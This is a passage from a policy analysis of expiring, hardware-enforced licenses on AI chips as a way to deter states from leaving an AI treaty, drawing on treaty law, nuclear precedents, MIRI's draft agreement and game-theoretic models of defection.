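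Licenses could also give a state chips that it could not otherwise buy. Petrie suggested in 2024 that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of MIRI's draft treaty, relies on the same incentive, since members could keep using AI chips under supervision and outsiders could not buy them. A state with no chip industry would then have to choose between chips with foreign controls and very few chips. Gomes reaches a related conclusion from the buyer's side, favoring chip-level checks under a multilateral body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Gomes mainly has in mind chips that report on their use, and does not propose that they stop working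 when a country leaves.

The third argument is that a government might accept the lock on its own chips mainly for assurance that its rivals will stay in the treaty. A state that limits its own AI development is relying on them to stay, and a clause that lets them leave on three months' notice gives it little protection. A rival's promise to stay is more credible if it would lose most of its AI computing by leaving.

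These arguments will persuade some states more than others. A country that makes no chips would gain the most from access but has the least power to bargain over terms. A country with its own chip factories can demand much more, and would probably refuse any arrangement that bound it more tightly than its main rival.

### Can a state consent in advance?

International law generally lets a state consent to an act that would otherwise wrong it. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, valid consent makes the act lawful toward the consenting state as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A state can consent in advance, so a treaty could provide that license renewals stop when a member withdraws, and specify the date and the chips affected. That consent would not cover a lapse during a trade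 dispute or a hidden command that destroyed the chips.

It is less clear whether the consent outlasts the treaty. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work, sets the default rule. The end of a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" (English text in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987), but leaves intact any right, obligation or legal situation that they created by carrying it out. When one state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, the same rule applies between that state and each remaining member from the day the withdrawal takes effect.

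Both sides could invoke this rule. The departing state would argue that it no longer owes the others anything, so it need not submit to their lock on its chips. The others would reply that the rule also releases them from any treaty duty to sign licenses for those chips, so they can stop providing that service.

The members' argument looks stronger if they only stop signing licenses, because they send no command and touch nothing on the state's territory. It is weaker if the state bought its chips outright under the treaty. The state could then argue that it had already acquired the right to own working chips, and that Article 70 protects this right.

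Drafters could avoid this dispute because Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The treaty could say that licenses end when membership does and that this clause survives withdrawal. Or it could have the licenses expire during the notice period, while the state is still bound by the treaty.

Without such a clause, the members could not easily defend an active shutdown as a penalty. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, only in response to another state's unlawful act, and a state that follows the treaty's withdrawal clause has not committed one.

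The state must also consent freely. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state was made to accept it by an unlawful threat of force. A treaty might therefore be void if holdouts accepted locked chips under threat of airstrikes, but probably not if they accepted them because they would otherwise be refused chips. No court has ruled on a lock of this kind, and if a state's licenses lasted 30 days, its chips would probably stop working before a court could decide its case.

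### Leasing chips instead of selling them

If the chips were sold, companies would own hardware that stopped working when the licenses lapsed. Those companies might have opposed the withdrawal, and they would want compensation, most likely from their own government. A lease would be legally simpler because the lessor would keep ownership, the lease would end when the state left the treaty, and the state would have agreed from the start to return the chips.

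Owning the chips and leasing them to the departing state would not help the other members recover them, because the chips would still be in that state's buildings. The members would depend on the license lock whatever the contract said. A lease is useful mainly because it makes the lapse look like the end of a rental rather than a seizure of property.

Leasing would also be expensive. MIRI's *Summary* of the revised draft puts the cost of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 700,000 locked H100 equivalents in the earlier example would cost the lessor about $22 billion. If the supplier's government were the lessor, leasing would add to the supplier's power. If a treaty body were the lessor, states that make their own chips would have to hand over ownership of them, which China and the United States would both find hard to accept.

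### The right to reclaim nuclear supplies

Buyers of nuclear technology have already accepted something similar. Under American law, a nuclear cooperation agreement with a state that lacks nuclear weapons must let the United States demand its material and equipment back if that state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Safeguards agreements let IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

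In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) encouraged more nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to demand back everything they had supplied. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, this right applies if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA finds it in noncompliance. The White House's summary says the right applies if a safeguards agreement ends.

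The two descriptions suggest different terms for an AI treaty. In one, a state loses its supplies just by leaving, while in the other it loses them because it has ended inspections. Treaty members could adopt the second approach and keep renewing a former member's licenses as long as it let inspectors monitor its chips. This would answer much of the complaint that disablement punishes a lawful exit, since the state could leave the treaty without losing its computing power. It would not help a state that left to do what the inspectors were there to prevent.

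According to the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, the resolution also offered buyers support for their right to peaceful nuclear energy under IAEA supervision, while urging states to curb exports to countries that had stopped complying with safeguards. MIRI's draft also offers access in return for supervision.

No supplier is publicly known to have used a right of return against a state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty or ended its safeguards. Suppliers have had few chances to do so, since North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it built its plutonium-producing reactor itself. Many countries have returned American and Russian reactor fuel, but they did so by agreement, under programs to remove weapons-usable uranium.

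Governments relied on pressure when North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, from June 2009, the UN Security Council demanded that the country "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty. North Korea has done neither. Its formal right to withdraw did not protect it from demands and sanctions, so a lapse of chip licenses would not be the first serious penalty that states had imposed on another state for leaving a treaty. But North Korea was determined enough to endure the penalties and stay out.

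The 2008 US-India nuclear agreement is a better guide to what a strong buyer might ask for. The United States kept the right to demand the return of what it supplied, but it must first consult India, give special consideration to keeping India's reactors running, and pay fair market value for whatever it removes. A chip treaty could include similar terms, with compensation for owners whose chips stop working.

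Suppliers' right to demand the return of nuclear supplies is a precedent, but a limited one. Buyers that accepted this right could still refuse a demand, delay or negotiate, whereas a license's expiry would disable the chips whether or not the state cooperated. The nuclear right also covers only foreign supplies and what a state produces with them, while a strict chip treaty would require the lock even on chips that members make themselves.

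### What MIRI's draft requires of a state that leaves

Scher and colleagues go much further than a right of return. Article XV of their draft allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires 12 months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI systems afterward. It must transfer every chip cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, to approved holders abroad, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

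The authors acknowledge that the measures "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". They think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, but concede that these are hard to build, citing North Korea as the example, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same withdrawal article. In its introduction, they say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that experts would have to review a real treaty.

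The notes to the revised draft describe expiring licenses as an option that the draft leaves out. According to the notes, states worried about withdrawals could require hardware locks on all new AI chips, with several parties approving each chip's continued operation. The notes also mention mutual kill switches and moving important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it. They describe the draft's own choice as "minimal deterrence methods".

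Article XV's terms are hard to call "minimal", since they require a departing state to ship away or destroy its data centers' chips. A license lapse would be gentler in one respect, because the chips would stay where they were and could start again if the state rejoined. It would also require less cooperation from the departing state. Article XV depends on a year of that cooperation, with force as the fallback.

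The revision did add one form of remote control. The earlier draft listed on-chip mechanisms among the ways to verify how members use their chips. The revised list includes "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. If that rule covers deactivation, only those two countries could block the disabling of their own chips.

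### What each concession would cost

Designers could soften a lapse in several ways, each of which leaves the departing state with more computing power or more time. The table applies one concession at a time to the earlier example of a state with 70% of its computing power in locked chips, 30-day licenses and evenly spread expiry dates.

| Concession | Computing power left | Decline ends |
|---|---|---|
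| None | 30% | Day 30 |
| Baseline allowance for small clusters | Up to 100%, with the locked chips usable only in small clusters | Day 30 |
| Exemption for a tenth of the locked chips | 37% | Day 30 |
| Locked chips slow down evenly over 300 days | 30% | Day 300 |
| 30-day appeal while renewals continue | 30% | Day 60 |

Aarne and Petrie compare a baseline allowance to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee some computing that no authority could take away. They would permit clusters as large as those malicious actors could probably get anyway.

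A cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100 equivalents performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second at full speed, so it would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the point at which the draft bans a training run. The same cluster could still run a useful model for a hospital. OpenAI built its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, to fit on a single chip with the H100's memory.

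The chips would have to prove that their cluster's links to the outside were slow. Otherwise, a state could join thousands of small clusters into a large one. Aarne and Petrie expect this proof to be very difficult in early devices and suggest adding it later. They also doubt that the arrangement would satisfy a major power, which would probably not accept being indefinitely excluded from developing the most advanced AI. It might be enough for a smaller state that mostly runs other people's models.

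**Exemptions for essential services.** Members could exempt essential work from a lapse through baseline rules that let any chip run a model the authorities have signed as safe. A hospital's diagnostic system would then keep working wherever its chips were. If members instead exempted particular chips by serial number, the state could move them all to a training center after leaving, because a chip cannot detect whether it is in a hospital.

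*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a model's dangers may emerge long after someone has approved it irrevocably, and that states that could approve their own workloads might undermine the common rules. If the approval covered only one exact version of a hospital's model, the hospital also could not update it after the state left, so the exemption would become less useful each year.

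Armed forces are the hardest case. An exemption would protect the users whom other members fear most, but without one, a defense ministry might block the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, though they admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. A simpler compromise would be to let each military keep a declared, limited stock of unlocked chips, so that its rivals could know in advance how many would still work after a lapse.

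Al Ramiah and colleagues envisage a shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its allowance. A gentler schedule could slow the chip a little each week, giving hospitals and banks time to move their most important work and the government time to reconsider. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before the withdrawal takes effect, so a state whose chips began to slow during the notice period could still decide to stay in the treaty.

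A gradual decline would let the departing state do much more computing. Over 300 days of even decline, the state in the table could do as much as in 195 days at full power, compared with about 100 days' worth over the same period with an ordinary 30-day lapse. If the other members feared that the state would rush to train a dangerous model, the gradual decline would give it more computing to do so. The schedule would also have to be built into the chip. Otherwise the state would depend on its former partners to keep signing licenses for lower speeds, and they might stop.

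A state might accept automatic disablement if it could appeal before its license renewal was refused. A state that has formally withdrawn has little to appeal, so this protection matters more to a member that the others accuse of having left in practice, or that suspects them of using the lock in an unrelated quarrel. The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so a short hearing could fit within one 30-day license period.

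Finding a judge is harder. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council settles disputes, which would make the United States and China judges in their own cases. Independent arbitrators would be fairer, but they could only tell the members to resume signing licenses. To enforce a ruling, they would need their own signing key, which would make them another issuer that a state could pressure.

A government might accept automatic disablement for a short period first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes binding commitments, in which owners lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time if their rivals do the same. Each side would renew well before its commitment ran out, so a failure to renew would warn the other. Two governments could try this for a year on some of their chips before risking the rest.

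Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which rules could only become more permissive. They see a serious drawback for safety rules, which may need tightening when new dangers appear. The drawback is much smaller for the grounds on which members may refuse a license, because those are less likely to need changing as the technology develops. Fixing them at the start would address the fear that a lock accepted for one purpose will later be used for another.

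The concessions that seem to weaken the treaty least are continued licenses for a state that stays under inspection and a fixed list of grounds for refusing a license. They protect a state against abuse but offer little to one that wants to escape the limits. Slow degradation weakens the treaty most, because it helps every departing state equally, whatever its reasons.

### Could a state be sure there is no second lock?

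A government that accepts the declared lock could still fear a hidden one, as Chinese regulators did with Nvidia's H20. The tamper response is an obvious concern because it is designed to destroy the chip. The flexHEG design would keep the tamper response physically separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote message could trigger it.

States would also want a say in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with open projects such as OpenTitan, a publicly documented security chip, because commercial security features are often hard to separate from a manufacturer's secret designs. Suspicious states might insist on a new design in which engineers from rival blocs justified every choice to one another, making it hard to slip in a pointless or strangely complicated feature.

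Rivals that could not work together could each supply their own version of a part. Besides the paired processors, Aarne and Petrie describe nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A third country could trust the result without trusting either bloc, as long as the two were not colluding.

However, open review would cover only the lock. The AI chip beside it would probably remain a trade secret, and an off-switch could be hidden among its tens of billions of transistors. The guarantee processor could block unexpected messages to the chip, but it could not stop a timer already inside it.

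States would also need to trust the factories that make the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing staff from each major bloc at every plant, sending chips at random to different testing sites, and shipping them in tamper-evident packaging. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a chosen country. Treaty members would pay intelligence agencies to try to corrupt the process and report how they did it.

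The last check is random sampling of finished devices. If inspectors test 1 in 1,000 devices, they have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. If they test a share *p* of all devices and *n* devices have been altered, the chance that they select no altered devices is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that they select at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Aarne and Petrie give the right figure for the chance of getting caught, but their footnote mislabels the second formula as the chance that inspectors sample none.

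Sampling is much better at detecting a hidden off-switch than tampering meant for a small theft. A saboteur who wanted to cripple a country would have to alter a large share of its chips, and if only 3,000 were altered, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who needed only 100 altered chips, perhaps to steal a model, would escape selection nine times out of ten. A government that distrusted the inspectors could repeat the test on chips it chose from its own deliveries, for the price of about one chip in every thousand.

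## Would expiring licenses make a treaty more stable?

A treaty is stable when every member expects to do better by staying than by leaving. Expiring licenses would disable a departing state's chips, so they should deter any state that cannot get around the license lock from leaving. But if a state had secretly broken the lock on its own chips while its rivals' locks still worked, the licenses could make leaving more attractive than it would have been without them.

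### When does a state gain by leaving?

Aarne and Petrie model the choice as a game between two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Either bloc can break the agreement to get ahead. They assume that the other then finds out and abandons the limits too, and that the two race until one dominates or a catastrophe ruins both. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- *U(W)* is how much a state values winning the race, if staying in the agreement is worth 1.
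- *P(doom)* is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI.
- *P(W|D)* is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win.

Aarne and Petrie give defeat a value of 0, the same as catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)*

and cooperation holds as long as this is less than 1.

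In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9. These multiply to 1.35, so cooperation holds unless the first defector's chance of winning is at least 1/1.35, or about 74%.

The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that only wanted to keep what it had would value winning at near 1, while one that valued every additional resource equally might value it at anywhere from 2 to 10. For the risk of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise this to 10% because the survey estimate included the possibility that countries would cooperate and probably left out lesser disasters, such as a war over AI.

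The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the first defector's chance of winning has to stay below 0.56 for the treaty to be stable. A greater fear of catastrophe can raise that limit, to 0.75 if the risk is one in three.

The paper misstates the condition under which cooperation is safe whatever the defector's chances of winning. It gives *P(doom)* > 1/*U(W)*, but the correct condition from the formula is *P(doom)* > 1 − 1/*U(W)*. When winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed only one in three, rather than the printed two in three. The two thresholds are equal when winning is worth 2, and above that the printed one is too low. If winning were worth 4, the agreement would count as safe under the printed condition at a 30% risk of catastrophe, although a state certain to win could expect 2.8 by defecting. The error does not affect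 the 0.74 limit.

With the values in Aarne and Petrie's example, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race would not join an agreement, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, more than the agreement. They suggest that such a state might still join, but it would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%, or receive concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

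### What a lapse would change

The same formula can apply to a state that leaves a treaty openly. The table keeps the values 1.5 and 0.9 and adds illustrative chances of winning, since no one has estimated the real ones.

| What happens when the state leaves | Its chance of winning | Value of leaving (staying is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips stop and its rivals' chips keep running | 0.3 | 0.405 |
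| Both sides' chips stop | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| No chips have locks, and both sides start racing at once | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| It has broken its lock, but its rivals can use all their chips | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| It has broken its lock, and its rivals' chips stay restricted | 0.9 | 1.215 |

A working lock gives the treaty a large margin of safety. Without locks, a state would leave if it valued winning at more than about 2.2. With a lock that stopped only the leaver's chips, that threshold would rise to 3.7.

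The last row is the dangerous one, and averaging it with the first row, weighted by the chance that a state breaks the lock, can hide that danger. If the chance is one in five, the average value of leaving is 0.567, which makes the treaty look safe. The average stays below 1 until the chance of a break reaches 73%.

The average is misleading because a state knows whether it has broken the lock on its own chips. Leaving is worth 0.405 to a state that has not, so it stays, and 1.215 to one that has, so it leaves. The treaty therefore fails one time in five. If two blocs each have an independent one-in-five chance of breaking their locks, there is a 36% chance that at least one will have a reason to leave.

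This also affects whether states would sign. Suppose a state cannot break the lock itself. Racing at even odds without a treaty is worth 0.675 to it. If it signs and its rival later breaks the lock and leaves, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 0.135. On these numbers, it should refuse to sign if it thinks its rival is more than about 38% likely to break the lock.

The fourth row suggests a remedy, which is to let the remaining members use all their chips as soon as a state leaves. The leaver might then not gain enough of an advantage even if it broke the lock. A two-of-three signing rule would allow this, but cross-signing between two blocs would not, because the leaver could stop its rival's chips by withholding its signatures.

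Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simple. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, so defeat should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the limit on the first defector's chance would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. If the licenses lapsed as intended, leaving would then be worth 0.594, still well below 1. The model also treats defection as all or nothing, whereas a real state might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to break the lock. It covers only states that leave to win an AI race. A government that left because of a war or a change of leadership might not make this calculation.

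### Verifying compliance or building in the rules

Aarne and Petrie tentatively favor agreements based on verification over agreements that the chips enforce, because a secret break is so dangerous. Under verification, a side that detects cheating can drop the limits the same day, so the first defector gains little and its chance of winning stays near 0.5.

With binding rules, a state could spend years secretly looking for a way around them. If it found one, it could build up a lead while its rivals worked to free their own chips. It could also keep its rivals restricted for longer by refusing to sign any change to the rules.

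Verification also has a serious weakness, because it leaves every member with a large stock of unrestricted chips, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If the agreement collapsed, members could immediately use all of those chips for forbidden work, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. But this danger could also make the agreement more stable, because in the model members have more reason not to start a race if it would be more dangerous.

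They allow one exception. Verification alone would be unstable if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules, because the others would have no time to respond. With nearly real-time monitoring, the state might have only hours. In April 2025 they did not find it particularly plausible that a state could do this so quickly.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson critiques a proposed US-China deal that would pause advances in AI software while allowing the stock of chips to grow. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as when the pause began. Davidson applies an estimate that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. If such progress would have taken a year at the start, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040.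 These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but they suggest that the exception could come to apply as a treaty aged, because a 30-day license would lapse too late to stop progress that fast.

Operating licenses fall between verification and binding rules. If a license controls only whether a chip runs, the remaining members can drop their limits as quickly as under verification, provided they can still sign their own licenses. The model therefore supports combining verification with licenses that need signatures from some members but not all.

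Licenses could also repair a weakness in verification. A government might divert chips to a secret data center and report them lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest that refusing licenses for the missing chips would help restore the other members' confidence, since the chips would be useless wherever they were. Refusing licenses would not work for chips without locks. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could prevent a deal that both sides want, because Beijing cannot prove its good faith to Washington if it does not know where all the smuggled chips in China are.

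### Vetoes instead of sabotage

The mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie propose would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing at any time, not just after a withdrawal. They also mention a narrower veto, covering only new kinds of training runs that advance the technology or large new deployments of existing models. This would do less damage to the rest of the economy but would be harder to build, because the chips would have to detect these uses.

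They describe the veto as a "less explosive" relative of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under that strategy, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Both arrangements give a state that is falling behind a way to stop the leader. Refusing a license destroys nothing, the members can reverse it, and the target has agreed to it in advance. But sabotage needs no special chips and no treaty, so states would probably return to it if someone broke the chips' license lock.

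In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of the veto in *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo, a co-author, calls the mechanism "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips made after the deal would stop working unless the rival country kept sending codes. Governments could also build their new data centers in third countries (America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, for example), where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the cryptographic version is the eventual goal, and cruder kill switches could serve until it is ready.

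Davidson's main objection is that the threat of retaliation, which deters a first strike between nuclear powers, would deter enforcement of this kind of treaty. The punishment for a violation is to stop the violator's chips, and a state will be deterred from doing that if the violator can stop its chips in return. If the United States broke the deal, China could enforce it and lose all its new computing power, or keep that power and race. Davidson thinks it would probably race.

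Kokotajlo accepts that disabling the chips would do enormous damage, and he wants it to, so that governments do it only to prevent something worse. He also concedes that the threat might be a bluff. If a new American president believed that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other countries were only moderately worried, they might not be willing to wreck their own economies to stop the United States from building it.

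One side would also lose more than the other. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep chips in storage, beyond their rival's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. Davidson calculates that if each side disabled the other's active chips, China would fall from over half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. Older unlocked chips would have the same effect under a license treaty, so the state that had bought the most chips before the treaty would have the least to fear from a mutual lapse.

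*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique from July, raises the opposite possibility, that China might gain from a mutual shutdown because its economy depends less on AI chips. Both could be true, since one comparison is about the AI race and the other is about the wider economy. Either way, a formally equal veto could heavily favor one side.

A rule that stops only the violator's chips would largely remove the remaining members' fear of retaliation in kind. They would then be more willing to enforce the treaty, but also freer to abuse it.

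### What could go wrong in a crisis

A state that expected to leave would save licenses, buy spare parts and postpone maintenance, but so would a state that only feared a shutdown. The other members could not easily tell the two apart, and they might refuse renewals before the state could save more licenses. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to leave sooner than planned. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out this spiral, which resembles the mobilization of armies before a war. A cap on saved licenses would make it less likely, because neither side would gain much by acting first.

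The last weeks before a lapse would also be dangerous. A government about to lose most of its computing power might put all of it into one large training run and skip the safety tests.

Members could also coerce each other by threatening to withhold renewals. Kokotajlo says that countries must not be able to threaten each other's chips "because they don't like the tariff that you put on them". In *AI 2040*, the prospect of retaliation is supposed to prevent this. With licenses, it might stop two large blocs from threatening each other, but either could still threaten a small member that held no signing key and so could not retaliate in kind.

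*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that *AI 2040* has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company develops a method that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and compares it unfavorably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results than a contest of power would. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. Such a deal may improve AI safety overall, but that would not reassure a government that was about to let its rival switch off its AI chips.

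A treaty could also disable chips by mistake. Radar can detect a missile launch, but as the same critique points out, dangerous AI development has no comparable signal, and governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. A formal notice of withdrawal is much clearer, so a treaty that stopped renewals only after such a notice would rarely disable chips by mistake. But it would do nothing about a state that cheated while remaining a member.

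Members could at least correct a mistaken refusal. If an issuer wrongly stopped signing 30-day licenses for three days, about a tenth of the affected chips would stop until they received new licenses. Sabotaged data centers would take months or years to rebuild. Davidson suggests changing the plan in *AI 2040* so that highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers when they detect a violation, which would remove human hesitation. Refusing licenses automatically would be a much milder form of this, but it would also remove the chance for someone to notice an error.

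Finally, a state might treat the loss of its chips as an attack. Kokotajlo wants disablement to be a bloodless way to avoid a world war, in contrast to firing missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, but he admits that disablement could still lead to a world war. The risk would be greater if the chips helped to run air defenses or analyze satellite images, because a lapse during a military standoff could then look like preparation for a strike, even if the issuer was only following the treaty. The state might then attack before more of its chips stopped. Keeping military warning systems on unlocked chips would reduce that danger, but would require a military exemption from the treaty.

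### Data centers that inspectors can watch and switch off

The main alternative is to gather AI chips into monitored data centers. A great advantage is that inspections could begin now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as they had access to the buildings. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors also work alongside staff and ask about their projects. More reliable monitoring would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose hardware.

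Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable to cut power to a whole building even if other checks leave doubts, but a state that leaves the treaty can expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations".

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that letting chips exist might leave other countries little time to stop a state that openly broke the agreement. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because people could go on using existing AI safely. Expiring licenses would be a compromise, since members could use their chips but a departing state could not, at least until it broke the lock.

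| | Monitored data centers | Expiring licenses | Data centers in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| When control could begin | Immediately, with basic inspections | After companies make and install locked chips | After companies build new sites abroad |
| What happens when the state leaves | It expels the inspectors and keeps its chips | Its chips stop as licenses run out, unless it has broken the lock | The host country can seize or shut down the chips |
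| Who could abuse the control | Anyone who controls the power supply | The states that sign licenses | The host government |

In the model, monitored data centers resemble an agreement without locks. If a state expels the inspectors and both sides start racing at once, leaving is worth about 0.675. Monitoring deters leaving less than a working lock would, but it avoids the worst case, in which only one side's chips are locked. Monitoring alone might therefore be safer for states that doubt the lock would work.

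States could also combine expiring licenses with inspections. If the issuer renewed licenses only after inspectors confirmed they still had access, a state that expelled them would begin to lose its computing power. Inspectors could also check the chips for tampering, which would make it harder for a state to break the license locks in secret before leaving the treaty. But they could not stop the state from practicing on a few hidden chips, or from finding a firmware flaw that it could use on every chip the day the inspectors left.
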